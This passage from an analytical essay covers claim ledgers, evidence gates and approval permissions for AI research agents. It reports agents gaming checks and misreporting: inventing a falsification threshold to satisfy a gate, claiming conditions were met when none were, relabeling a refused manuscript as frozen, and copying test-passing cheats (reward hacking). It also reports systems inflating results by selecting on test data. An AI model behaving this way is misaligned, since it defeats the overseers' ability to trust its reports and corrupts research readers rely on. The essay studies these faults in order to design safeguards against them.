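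Li also wants every licensed claim paired with a non-claim, the stronger statement that the evidence does not license. In one example, Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes biomedical hypotheses, suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, and some of them acted against tumor cells in laboratory tests on particular cell lines. The licensed claim includes the cell lines and the experts who guided the tests, while the non-claim is that Co-Scientist found a clinically validated therapy. In a ledger, the non-claim records the upgrade a writing agent is most likely to make, and a reviewer can look for it in the title and abstract as well as the text. Li points out that a title can imply more than the evidence licenses even when the paper's sentences are literally accurate.

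The framework has its own scale, from L0, a hypothesis that the AI proposed, to L6, a finding ready for use in a drug or material. The scale measures something different from SIBYL's states, so a claim that rests on a simulation is at L1, "computational support", even if SIBYL has audited every number in it. Li did not test any of this on a working system, and each field would have to define its own Req and Sup before software could apply them.

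### One entry worked through

The early version of one SIBYL project made a claim that a ledger should have stopped. The project studied diffusion language models, which write text by repeatedly refining many words at once. Several techniques make these models faster, and the project claimed that their speedups multiply, so combining a technique that made a model 1.5 times as fast with one that made it twice as fast would make it three times as fast.

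The evidence for pairs of techniques came from a pilot with two random seeds on 200 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a standard grade-school math benchmark. Wang and colleagues give a range across seeds of 1.292 to 1.478, presumably for the combined speedup. Treating these as two draws from a normal distribution gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about 0.2 to 2.6, which includes both a severe slowdown and a more than twofold speedup. The draft also claimed results for six pairs when only three were feasible.

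SIBYL later adopted an explicit rule that any result for a pair on fewer than 500 problems must have the label "pilot estimate" and a confidence interval, and that a core claim about a pair needs all 1,319 problems and three seeds. If the spread between seeds stayed the same, a third seed would narrow the interval considerably, to between about 1.06 and 1.71. That is still wide, though using all the problems should also reduce the spread. The rule doesn't cover a result on 800 problems, for example, and the cautious choice would be to keep labeling it a pilot estimate.

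A made-up ledger entry for this claim could combine ResearchLoop's fields with SIBYL's states and Li's non-claim:

```
id:                 PAIR_01
research_question:  Do the speedups of techniques A and B multiply?
claim_class:        empirical
statement:          On GSM8K, the speedups of A and B multiply.
status:             blocked
evidence_state:     pilot signal
exploratory:        yes
evidence_so_far:    2 seeds, 200 of 1,319 problems
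required_evidence:  3 seeds, 1,319 problems, for A, B and A with B
paper_section:      pilot results only
not_claimed:        That the speedups multiply on the full set,
                    on other tasks or for other pairs.
```

The state of the evidence determines what the paper may contain. The letters in these invented sentences stand for numbers that only the full experiment could supply.

| State | Permitted sentence |
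|---|---|
| Execution completed | "We ran A and B together on 200 GSM8K problems with two seeds." |
| Pilot signal | "In a pilot on 200 of 1,319 GSM8K problems, A and B together gave speedups of 1.29 and 1.48 with two seeds." |
| Analysis-ready evidence | "On all 1,319 problems with three seeds, the mean speedups were a for A, b for B and c for both; we have not yet validated these figures." |
| Paper-ready evidence | "On GSM8K, the combined speedup was c (95% interval c₁ to c₂), compared with a × b if the speedups multiplied." |
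| Audited claim, if the prediction held | "On GSM8K, the speedups of A and B multiplied to within d%." |
| Audited claim, if it failed | "On GSM8K, A and B together were slower than their separate speedups predicted." |

SIBYL's next round of experiments produced evidence against PAIR_01. One technique gave a speedup of only about 1.16, and others interfered with each other, so the project changed its thesis from multiplication to interference. PAIR_01 should move to "contradicted" only if the contrary evidence meets the same requirements. The interference claim needs its own entry, starting at the lowest status. Wang and colleagues don't report how many problems and seeds they used to test it, and if they used fewer than 500 problems, it is also a pilot estimate under their own rule.

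### A controlled study of ResearchLoop

Xia and Wang tested whether their system, ResearchLoop, reduces unsupported claims. They prepared 16 tasks in software-engineering research, such as finding the cause of a slowdown or reconciling conflicting results. For each task, the agent had to write a report on a folder of realistic logs, configuration files and benchmark results. They used Qwen3.6-27B as the language model and ran each task at three temperature settings, which they call seeds. The six conditions were the full system, two ordinary prompts, and three versions of ResearchLoop, each with one component removed. Each condition had 48 runs, except one, which lost a run.

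A script extracted the claims from every report and classified each as supported or unsupported.

| Condition | Unsupported claims, compared with the full system |
|---|---|
| Unstructured assistant | 8.43 points higher |
| Step-by-step prompt | 8.47 points higher |
| ResearchLoop without the evidence gate | 5.41 points higher |
| ResearchLoop without the research-question structure | 3.39 points higher |
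| ResearchLoop without the audit | 5.82 points higher |

The full system reduced the rate of unsupported claims by 63% compared with the unstructured assistant, which implies a fall from about 13% to 5%. The reduction exceeded the 40% threshold Xia and Wang had set beforehand.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. A task-by-task comparison of the two conditions gave a p-value of 0.081. The comparison used a test for independent groups, although every task appeared in both conditions, and a paired test might have been more sensitive. The gate seemed to help more on complex tasks (6.4 points) than on simple ones (2.6 points), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67).

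An earlier version of the experiment, with 225 runs, found that the evidence gate had no effect. Xia and Wang describe that experiment as adequately powered and do not explain why the later study came out differently. Between the two studies, they corrected an error in the audit script, which had counted introductory sentences as unsupported claims. The error had mainly counted against the system without the gate, which made the gate look better, so it cannot explain the earlier null result. They list the gate's effect in the earlier experiment as "blocked", but by their own definitions "contradicted" seems closer, since the evidence wasn't missing. To their credit, they kept the result in the ledger, so readers can disagree with the label.

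The full system also made fewer claims, which could account for the whole improvement. If an unstructured report contained 100 claims, 13 of them unsupported, deleting nine of those 13 would lower the unsupported share to about 4% without adding any evidence. Whether that is good depends on which claims were deleted.

### Whether the audit measures paperwork

The script counted a claim as supported if it referred directly to a file, table, metric or computation in the folder. It did not check whether the file agreed with the claim. "Latency fell by 12% (results.csv)" would pass even if the file showed a rise, and a true sentence without a reference would fail. Agents using ResearchLoop are told to tie claims to evidence, so an audit that counts references is almost bound to favor it. Xia and Wang accept that a claim with a complete trace can be scientifically weak and that gates can become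 paperwork. Their sample gate for empirical claims has this weakness too, because it checks only that the three required files exist.

The builders of AFS saw agents exploit such checks. One gate required a numerical threshold that would falsify the hypothesis. For a historical question with nothing to measure, the agent made up a threshold, under which a 30-year gap would weaken the hypothesis and a 20-year gap would refute it. *Research-Native by Construction* concludes that "a gate that asks for a form produces the form". Another check required at least five citations of recorded claims, so an agent could pass by scattering five identifiers through a paper, while a short paper with three sound citations would fail. When AFS refused to freeze one manuscript, the agent saved the file again, labeled as frozen.

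One remedy is to compute a claim's status from the evidence every time instead of storing what an agent reports. AFS does this for the conditions that a research question must meet, after an agent reported 11 of 12 conditions fulfilled when none of its entries matched the required ones. *AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to sentences, keeping a sentence only if every claim it relies on is currently supported or verified. When the system rejects a piece of evidence, it updates all the claims linked to that evidence. Prajwal Niraula had to make such updates himself for Kepler's planets after Gaia data led to corrected sizes for their stars. *EviGraph* (2026) finds the earliest weak link in a chain of evidence and redoes everything that depends on it before any writing begins. It reports a claim support rate 40% above that of the best competing system.

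Computed statuses stop an agent from lying about its paperwork, but the software must still check the evidence to determine whether a claim is right. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents a tool that does this for simple claims. Someone first translates the claim into a precise comparison, such as "A exceeds B on these four datasets", and the tool then checks it against the reported numbers. The tool found all 553 errors the researchers had planted in tables, while two AI judges given the same evidence found 342 and 319. It also found two sentences in real papers that contradicted the papers' tables, and the papers' authors confirmed both errors.

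However, of 243 claims in 33 collections of research records, He and colleagues could translate and link only 54 to evidence, and the tool reached a verdict on 40. Most of the others needed a different kind of check. Even a correct verdict shows only that the claim fits the reported numbers, which may come from a bad experiment.

Some evidence suggests that ResearchLoop improves results as well as record-keeping. In a separate test, Xia and Wang gave a coding agent 50 steps from SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems with official tests. The agent passed 7 alone and 24 with ResearchLoop. The official tests run the code, so references to files cannot raise the score. But Xia and Wang ran each condition only once, and the gain may come from working more methodically, with little contribution from the ledger. The baseline may also have been unusually weak. In an earlier experiment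 with competition mathematics, an unstructured prompt produced correct solutions to only 1 of 30 problems, while ResearchLoop's five-step procedure produced 20.

A trace is therefore best treated as a prerequisite for checking a claim. With one, a reviewer can open the file a number should come from instead of searching for it. Li warns against "provenance-to-warrant drift", in which people mistake a well-documented claim for a well-supported one.

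### Whether a ledger suppresses tentative findings

In principle, a ledger doesn't have to suppress anything. PAIR_01 is blocked as a general claim, but the paper may report it as a pilot at any time. ResearchLoop also has lighter gates for exploratory work that isn't yet meant for a paper. Still, an agent under these rules might stop making tentative claims or looking for them.

Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *StatefulDiscovery*. They gave agents 40 real datasets without a question to answer and asked for findings. An AI judge scored each claim from 1 to 5 on how well the evidence supported it and, separately, on how much it added to a basic analysis. Claims that scored at least 4 on both counted as high-quality. The researchers then added the parts of their system one by one.

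| Version of the system | Claims | High-quality claims |
|---|---|---|
| Structured hypotheses, no check on claims | 277 | 62 |
| Plus a check that sets each claim's status | 142 | 38 |
| Plus a step that uses the statuses to choose what to study next | 261 | 64 |
| Complete system, but without saved records | 184 | 24 |

The check alone halved the number of claims and removed 24 of the high-quality ones. This loss disappeared when the system also used the statuses to decide whether to pursue a direction, switch or stop, so that a weakly supported claim could lead to another experiment. Without saved records, the complete system produced fewer than half as many high-quality claims, which suggests that a lasting record helps discovery. Each version ran separately on the same tasks, so some of the differences may be noise. Two human experts rated samples of the claims, and the judge's scores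 were within one point of their average for 86% of claims on support and 92% on added value.

OpenEvolve, one of the competing systems in the comparison, had the best-supported claims, with an average of 4.78 out of 5, but only 16 of its 351 claims were high-quality. About a fifth only reported which data were available or whether a file had the right format. A supervisor who judged agents by the share of admitted claims in the ledger would encourage them to maximize support alone.

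A check does more damage if it stops the work than if it only limits the wording. AFS once had a layer of checks that could stop a run. In 324 transcripts, its builders found 87 cases in which an agent repeatedly failed a check, and in 76 of those the agent never passed. The writing agent started 17 times and never finished. The builders removed the layer and now send the results of the same checks to a reviewer.

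A more selective gate might avoid the trade-off. *Triage-PiEvo* (2026) describes one that tests new evidence on held-out cases before a research agent may learn from it. In constructed tests, it rejected all the unreliable evidence, including errors that reproduced perfectly, and kept every real mechanism. When the researchers reversed one mechanism partway through, the system detected the change in round 17, withdrew the old principle and everything derived from it in round 18, and had found the new best solution by round 23. The researchers knew which mechanisms were real because they had planted them. Nobody knows this for a new pilot, so a gate strict enough to stop every false claim will probably also hold back some true ones.

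## Dividing authority among writer, critic, supervisor and human

A ledger records a claim's status separately from the prose, but somebody still has to be able to change that status. If every agent can edit the ledger, a writing agent can change "pilot signal" to "audited claim" and then write a strong abstract that matches the ledger. The ledger therefore needs permissions, which Wang and colleagues assign by role.

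### The SIBYL rule, role by role

The writer in SIBYL may combine validated claims into an argument and may downgrade a pilot result, but may not upgrade one. When the evidence for a claim is weak, Wang and colleagues expect the writer to weaken or remove the sentence and the planner to receive a validation task.

A critic's objection must become either a task or a boundary condition (a limit on what the claim covers), not stay a comment that nobody acts on. For example, a critic may object that an augmentation setting performed best, but only one random seed was run. The task would be to run four more seeds, and the boundary condition would be to add "with one seed" to the claim in the paper.

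One of SIBYL's projects on sparse autoencoders shows what can happen when no agent has to act on a sound recommendation. In its reflections, the system had nine times recommended a script to compare the paper's numbers with the raw data by the project's eighth iteration. It found the false 12.3% rate in that iteration, and only then did the check become a required step before any further writing. By the eleventh iteration the script existed, the paper passed 51 of its 53 checks, and the headline ratio had dropped from 4.1 to 2.7.

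The supervisor decides whether a project advances, and may let it advance only if the remaining risks are clearly bounded. In SIBYL's project on weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's weights small during training, the thirteenth iteration revealed corrupted controls and negative results hidden in earlier drafts. SIBYL sent the project back. In the next iteration, it repaired the method, which passed all nine stability tests, and narrowed the main claim. It then let the project advance, with an unresolved difference in training budgets on record.

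A scheduler may run long experiments, but it should start with quick checks when an experiment is likely to yield little evidence. SIBYL once ran a 54-minute pilot to learn that a method for speeding up a model made it about 15 times slower, which a ten-minute test could have shown.

Wang and colleagues give humans a role at the end of the process, when human authors must be able to understand, defend and rewrite the final submission. The paper doesn't describe a step at which a human upgrades a claim.

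### Eight events in SIBYL's files

To see whether criticism changed anything, Wang and colleagues searched the saved files of their own projects for "conversion events". In each event, a trail through the files connects a signal at iteration *t* to a changed action at iteration *t* + *k*, where *k* is the latency. They found eight they were confident about, with a median latency of one iteration and a maximum of three. In one, the image-augmentation pilot produced a "go" signal, and SIBYL blocked full-scale claims in the same iteration. In another, the quality gate sent a project without a review score back to review.

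The audit shows that an outsider could trace such changes in the files, and Wang and colleagues claim no more than that. They marked the events by hand, in a system they had built, and did not count the signals that changed nothing, so the eight events could be most of the signals or a small fraction. The longest latency also looks understated, because it seems to run from the ninth time the validation script was recommended, rather than the first, to the script's completion.

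Wang and colleagues also compared SIBYL's plans after its internal review score fell and after it rose. After a fall, 56 of the 88 planned tasks were experiments or controls, and only one concerned claims or writing. After a rise, 31 of 55 were experiments or controls, and again only one concerned claims or writing. The mix of work was much the same in both cases, so the experiments planned after a fall may not have been a response to criticism.

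None of this tests the limit on the writer. A proper test would give a writing agent a reason and the means to try to upgrade a pilot. Wang and colleagues suggest planting faults in a project, including claims that present a pilot as a full experiment, but they have not done this. The closest case without planted faults is discouraging, because the latest draft on image augmentation made full-scale claims even though SIBYL had blocked them.

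### Why the limit falls on the writer

A writer who rewords a claim produces no new data. Rewording changes neither the prior odds of the hypothesis nor the power of the test, so it cannot make the finding more likely to be true. Every other role can sometimes contribute something that bears on a claim's status. For example, an experimenter can run more seeds, and a critic can find a flaw.

The writer also controls how strong the evidence looks to anyone who reads only the paper. Wang and colleagues say overclaiming arises when the writer "holds full claim authority".

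The rule does not mention the experimenter, which seems to be a gap. The experimenter chooses the metric, the seeds and when to stop, so it has at least as many ways to make a pilot look conclusive. The researchers who put spin on their clinical trials had usually run those trials themselves. The reasoning behind the rule applies to anyone whose work the claim reports.

A more basic objection is that one language model may play all the roles, so the writer and the supervisor differ only in their instructions. Limiting who may upgrade a result is still useful, because each upgrade is then logged as a separate act that somebody can review. But this works only if software enforces the limit. An agent can ignore an instruction not to edit the ledger, and in the AFS system an agent relabeled a manuscript as frozen after the software had refused to freeze it.

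A writing agent may sometimes be right that a claim deserves a higher status. For instance, it might notice that a second experiment in the logs already tested the claim on fresh data. It can then propose the upgrade and point to the file. In such cases, the rule delays the upgrade slightly but loses no information.

### Many may lower a claim, few may raise it

Under SIBYL's rule, a writer can lower a claim and a critic's objection can lead to a downgrade, but neither can raise a claim. This asymmetry makes sense because a claim needs every part of its support, so one broken part is enough to lower it. In SIBYL's other sparse-autoencoder project, for example, the duplicate replicates were a broken part that anyone could have found by comparing the files. Raising a claim, however, requires evidence that one party produces and another judges.

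When any reviewer can downgrade a claim alone, sound claims get downgraded too. Suppose five reviewers have this power, and each independently catches half of the false claims and wrongly objects to a tenth of the sound ones.

| Objections needed to downgrade | False claims lowered | Sound claims lowered |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 97% | 41% |
| Two of five | 81% | 8% |

The first rule suits a claim that is about to leave the system, where an error does serious harm. The second may be better for deciding what to study next. Wrongly downgraded claims are also harder to discover than false ones, because readers can't challenge the handling of a finding they never saw.

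Wang and colleagues recognize the related danger that a system will turn one bad experience into a general ban. They propose that lessons lose weight over time, link to their sources and include conditions for reopening the question. A downgrade could work the same way, with a note of what would reverse it. If the objection proves mistaken, the approver should be able to restore the old status on the original evidence, without a new experiment.

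Downgrading a claim also must not upgrade its opposite. If "flipping improves accuracy" loses its support, "flipping does not improve accuracy" is still untested. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied made roughly this mistake when they treated failed pilots as findings.

### Approval by an authenticated human

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, describe a stricter design, in which agents may propose an approval but never grant one. They call the approved plan a study contract and write it as

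C = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, Π)

Q is the question and the permitted scope of the claims, D identifies the data, and A lists the arms, or conditions to compare. M contains the metrics and decision rules, R lists the expected runs, and O specifies the evidence each claim requires. H records who has authority and what they have approved. Π defines which changes an agent may make during the work, such as retrying a failed run.

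An agent may read the contract, propose a revision and carry out the work, but it cannot write its own approval into H. The approval is tied to a digital fingerprint of the plan, so changing the plan afterward invalidates the approval. Only a human whose identity the system has verified outside the agent's channel may approve the plan, waive a requirement, authorize the use of data or promote a report, and typing "looks good" in a chat does not count as doing so.

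Waks and Glocker tested this by setting out to attempt 14 transitions without authorization. The software refused 11, and none of the attempts changed anything. The test never reached the other three, which went through MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, so Waks and Glocker recorded the test as not passed. That was right, because an agent needs only one open route to make an unauthorized transition, and many agents use MCP routinely.

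In another test, the software blocked a claim that went beyond its approved scope and returned the widest scope the contract allowed, but this test also did not pass overall. Promotion, the step most like an upgrade, is the least finished. The prototype does not yet reliably block promotion in ordinary use, and no human has promoted any of the reports it has prepared.

Waks and Glocker also distinguish three powers a reviewer can have: objecting that a claim may be unsupported, issuing a verdict that it is, and stopping its release. Many AI reviewers have only the first two. SIBYL's rule gives a critic something in between, because its objection must have a consequence but the critic doesn't choose which.

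### Approval by someone other than the author

An approver verified to be human may still not be independent. A researcher who started the agents and wants the paper may be as biased toward upgrading a claim as the writing agent is by its prompt.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) sets approval rules for a different kind of text, the policies and reference documents that a company's AI agents consult. Each document starts as a draft, and agents see only published versions. Viewers may read a document, Editors may also change it, and Reviewers may also approve it for publication. But no one, including a Reviewer, may approve a version they wrote. The software enforces this rule when a document's status changes, so an agent cannot avoid it by using a different app. It also records each approval in a tamper-evident history.

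The same rule would work for a claim ledger, but it is off by default, because someone working alone has nobody else to ask. It also compares identities, which are typically email addresses, so two agents built on one model could satisfy it with two addresses, even if they would make the same mistakes.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, separate the supervisor from the work more thoroughly. In their system, Station, six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers in an internal archive. An agent that has published a paper can become the Supervisor. From then on it may not submit experiments or papers or suggest research directions, so it has no new results of its own to favor.

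Station's Supervisor holds the other agents to a direction for at least 60 rounds and refuses nearly all requests to switch early, so that they don't abandon hard questions for easy ones. It does not judge evidence, and a separate AI reviewer decides which papers enter the archive. On one task, Station rediscovered 75.8% of the findings in a published paper that the agents had not seen, compared with 57.9% without the Supervisor and periodic self-review. Du and Chung removed both features at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Supervisor alone contributed.

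### Who may do what

The table combines these designs into one set of permissions. The human approver is a named person who neither ran the experiment nor wrote the claim. Cells marked "inferred" follow from the reasoning above and do not appear in any of the designs.

| Permission | Writer | Critic | Supervisor | Human approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a new status | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (inferred) |
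| Word the claim | Yes, from validated claims | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Suggest changes only (inferred) |
| Object | Yes (inferred) | Yes, and the objection must become a task or boundary | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Downgrade | Yes | Yes, through an objection | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Allow advancement | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes, with scoped risks | Yes (inferred) |
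| Upgrade | No | No | No | Yes |
| Publish | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |

The writer's permissions to word and downgrade claims, the critic's role, and the supervisor's power over advancement all come from SIBYL. The agents' permissions in the first row come from study contracts, as does the row on upgrading, if promoting a report counts as upgrading its claims. The requirement that someone other than the author approve comes from ContextNest. An experimenter would have the writer's permissions, except that it would not word the paper.

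The supervisor's "No" under upgrading is the most debatable entry, because SIBYL leaves the question open. The supervisor's job is to keep projects moving. If it could also upgrade claims, it could unblock a project by relabeling a claim instead of ordering the missing experiment.

### Whether the approver may be an AI

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) argues for a human on grounds of accountability. It holds that someone is morally responsible for an act only if they caused it, had a duty concerning it, and are a moral agent, meaning they can understand a duty and act on it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop caused the damage but is not to blame, though a parent who should have been watching may be.

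Resnik and colleagues compare today's AI agents to the child, though they acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower bar for moral agency. They conclude that human scientists must oversee the agents, disclose what the agents did and answer for the research after publication, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for invented data. They consider it reckless to use AI in research without reviewing the output, and under US federal rules recklessness can be enough for a finding of misconduct.

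This argument is about authorship and does not justify a ban on AI approvers. A parent can be responsible for a plate their child broke without having approved everything the child did. Likewise, a laboratory head could be responsible for an AI that upgrades claims, provided they chose it carefully and checked how well it performed. However, Resnik and colleagues want people involved at crucial decision points, and upgrading a pilot result is surely one.

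Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems cannot answer for papers but denies that scientific authorship requires this. Levy considers making each author responsible only for their own intellectual contribution. A ledger would make that practical by naming the person who approved each upgrade. That person would answer for one claim and the evidence they saw, which is more realistic than answering for everything in a long paper.

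Ai2, which develops AI models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 US researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), they wanted agents whose work people could check, whose actions were visible, and which left someone responsible for the results. They disagreed on which tasks to hand over. One biologist would not use AI to generate ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Ai2 calls the study exploratory, and 17 people from an existing network cannot represent scientists in general.

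Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that human approval can work at the speed of agents. Their agents produced 45 potential papers and eight experimental programs in a few weeks, and the two estimate that reviewing them at three days each would take about 160 working days. People under that pressure would approve work they had not read, and "from the outside a signature looks the same as a review". *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* raises a similar worry, that scientists will pay less attention as AI systems improve, and points to accidents with self-driving cars.

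Gusev and Bernal Neira also see no reason in principle why an agent could not review as well as a person. In their runs, agents found and corrected every known error before any human had looked. This evidence is limited because no human independently reviewed the same material, and most errors the agents missed would still be unknown. But human reviewers miss many errors too, so the fair comparison is with ordinary peer review.

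The main weakness of AI reviewers is that they tend to make the same mistakes. If nine reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of missing an error, all nine would miss it about once in 50,000 times. But Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes, and two independent reviewers would both miss the error 9% of the time.

One proposal is to decide whether agents may upgrade results by measuring how often they are wrong. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that agents had accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models changed. If they checked 100 claims and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 3%. A field could then let agents judge some kinds of results and leave others to people. A person or an institution would still be responsible for acting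 on a review.

The two sides therefore agree that a human or an institution must answer for the work, but disagree about how much of it a human must inspect. Requiring human approval only for upgrades would narrow that disagreement. If each of the 45 papers depended on two claims that needed upgrading, and each decision took half a day, the decisions would take 45 working days, or nine weeks, so some sampling would probably still be necessary. It would be sensible to let AI reviewers object and downgrade now, and to let them upgrade a kind of claim only after audits in that field had shown how often they were wrong. Until then, leaving a backlog of claims labeled "pilot" is a smaller problem than confirming claims that nobody has read.

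### When the system accepts something it should not

A wrong upgrade may also change how other agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code that passed the faulty test. In most experiments, they could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, often labeled as accepted or rejected.

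Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also rose without an example when agents were told what would be accepted. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such message.

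Correcting the record afterward helped only partly. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 82% of agents still cheated if the record already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. Cheating also continued with a good AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who saw those cheats, 59 went on to cheat, and some may have learned the method from a submission the reviewer had correctly rejected.

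Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while several OpenAI models usually copied the cheat. Vaid notes that another team, using older models, found a Claude model copying more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may depend on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Nobody has shown that agents copy an inflated scientific claim as readily as they copy a cheat in code.

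If they do, other writing agents would learn from a wrongly upgraded pilot what the system lets through, and downgrading it later would not fully undo that. This is a further reason to make upgrades harder than downgrades, and a reason to limit what writing agents see in the ledger. Planners and approvers need the blocked claims, but a writing agent can work from the admitted claims and properly labeled pilots alone. Starting each task with a fresh agent may also help. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, even though the second problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty, and 39% when a new agent took over with only the notes of one that had seen a cheat.

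## Checking the evidence before a claim is upgraded

Whoever approves upgrades needs to know what to check, because a claim can fail in ways the paper doesn't show. The table lists five checks from weakest to strongest. Its last column uses SIBYL's names for the states of evidence and adds "confirmed" for a result that has passed a test on new evidence, with the test fixed in advance.

| Check | Error it catches | Highest status it can justify |
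|---|---|---|
| The number appears in the project's files | Some invented numbers | None |
| The number comes from the right run | A real number attached to the wrong experiment, model or metric | Paper-ready evidence |
| The code does what the paper describes | Leaked answers, undisclosed shortcuts, a method that nobody ran | Audited claim |
| The result recurs on new seeds or data | Luck, and picking the best of many attempts | Confirmed, if the test was fixed in advance |
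| Separately written code gives the same result | A bug that every rerun repeats | Confirmed, and no longer dependent on one program |

A claim should pass the checks that take little work before anyone starts the ones that take more. New data and new code catch different errors, so neither replaces the other. Separately written code will reproduce a chance result if it uses the same data, and a bug in the original code can produce the same false result on new data.

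### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced numbers from the papers that nine agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*. They labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and the remaining 211 were reported results. The agents' files supported 158 of those results but not the other 53.

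Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 did appear in the files, but as measurements of something else. Weighted to represent all the numbers in the sampled papers, that share was about four in five. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the score of the baseline the method was supposed to beat. Another reported a "CNOT overhead multiplier" of 1.57, a measure of the resources a quantum computation needs, but the only matching entry was a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

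An approver learns very little by searching the files for a number, because a project with thousands of saved results contains almost any short number somewhere. In the two samples, such a search found a match for 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something.

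Given this finding, the high rates of fabrication in other studies, such as FabScore, may include real numbers put in the wrong place. These errors still mislead readers, but they need a different remedy. If software copied numbers from the result files into the paper, agents would have fewer chances to attach them to the wrong experiment.

All of this comes from one benchmark, and members of the research team labeled the numbers. A second annotator independently labeled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 94%. But when the first annotator relabeled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the old labels, a quarter of the labels changed, always toward "wrong source". Misattribution may therefore be somewhat more common than the study reports.

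### Tracing 100 claims

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that looks for the right source:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number, and ignores large dumps of raw data.
2. It scores each entry by how many words its label and file path share with the sentence or table cell in the paper.
3. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. It certifies the claim only if the real number scores at least 0.12 and beats all ten.

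If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words that identify the entry, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

For example, nine words in the paper and four in the label, with three in common, give 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. In one paper, a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy. Another paper reported 0.1000 as the result of a sensor encoder. That number occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the reported number.

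The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators judged 78 of those traceable, or 92%. The sample deliberately contained extra certified claims. Across all claims in the papers, the program would certify only about 23%. For a set of papers with 100 such claims, the outcome would be roughly this:

| | Claims | Traceable to the right source |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the program | 23 | 21 |
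| Sent to a person | 77 | 44 to 55 |

Most of the claims sent to a person are therefore traceable too. An approver who downgraded all 77 would be wrong about 44 to 55 of them. A claim without a certificate should keep its current status until someone has checked it.

A language model could help that person decide where to start. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. Among claims not used for tuning, there were 52 that both methods accepted, and 51 of those acceptances were correct. When the model accepted a claim that the program left uncertified, it was right 80% of the time, which is accurate enough for sorting a queue but not for upgrading a claim.

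Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the program on 99 of the 135 papers. On average, it certified 76% of the claims in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was among the seven, at 14%, although the benchmark's judge had rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's. The judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 may get its headline numbers right but be careless with the rest. An approver could test this by checking a random sample of the numbers in a paper.

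### What a reviewer can see without the code

A number can come from the run that the paper names even though that run didn't do what the paper describes. This was the most common integrity fault in *Into the Unknown*. The judge marked 52% of the criteria that compared code with paper as failed, but only 1% of those that looked for hard-coded results. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another described a term in its model that the final simulation never used.

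*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two open systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2, to find out how much of this a reviewer can detect from a paper. The systems had to build a classifier that decides whether a sequence of colored shapes obeys a hidden rule. The researchers invented this task so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

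In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a good method should have scored at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had used part of the dataset or made up its own, and its papers didn't always say so. It had not trained on the test data.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which result to report. They took five finished candidates from each project and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. The AI Scientist-v2 then picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 49% of 200 trials, which it had never done before the reversal. In Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were using the test set to pick a winner, so the winner's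 test score was no longer fresh evidence. Readers can't see this from the paper the system writes, because it includes only the winner.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect four kinds of fault. Half of the projects they gave it had the fault in question, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

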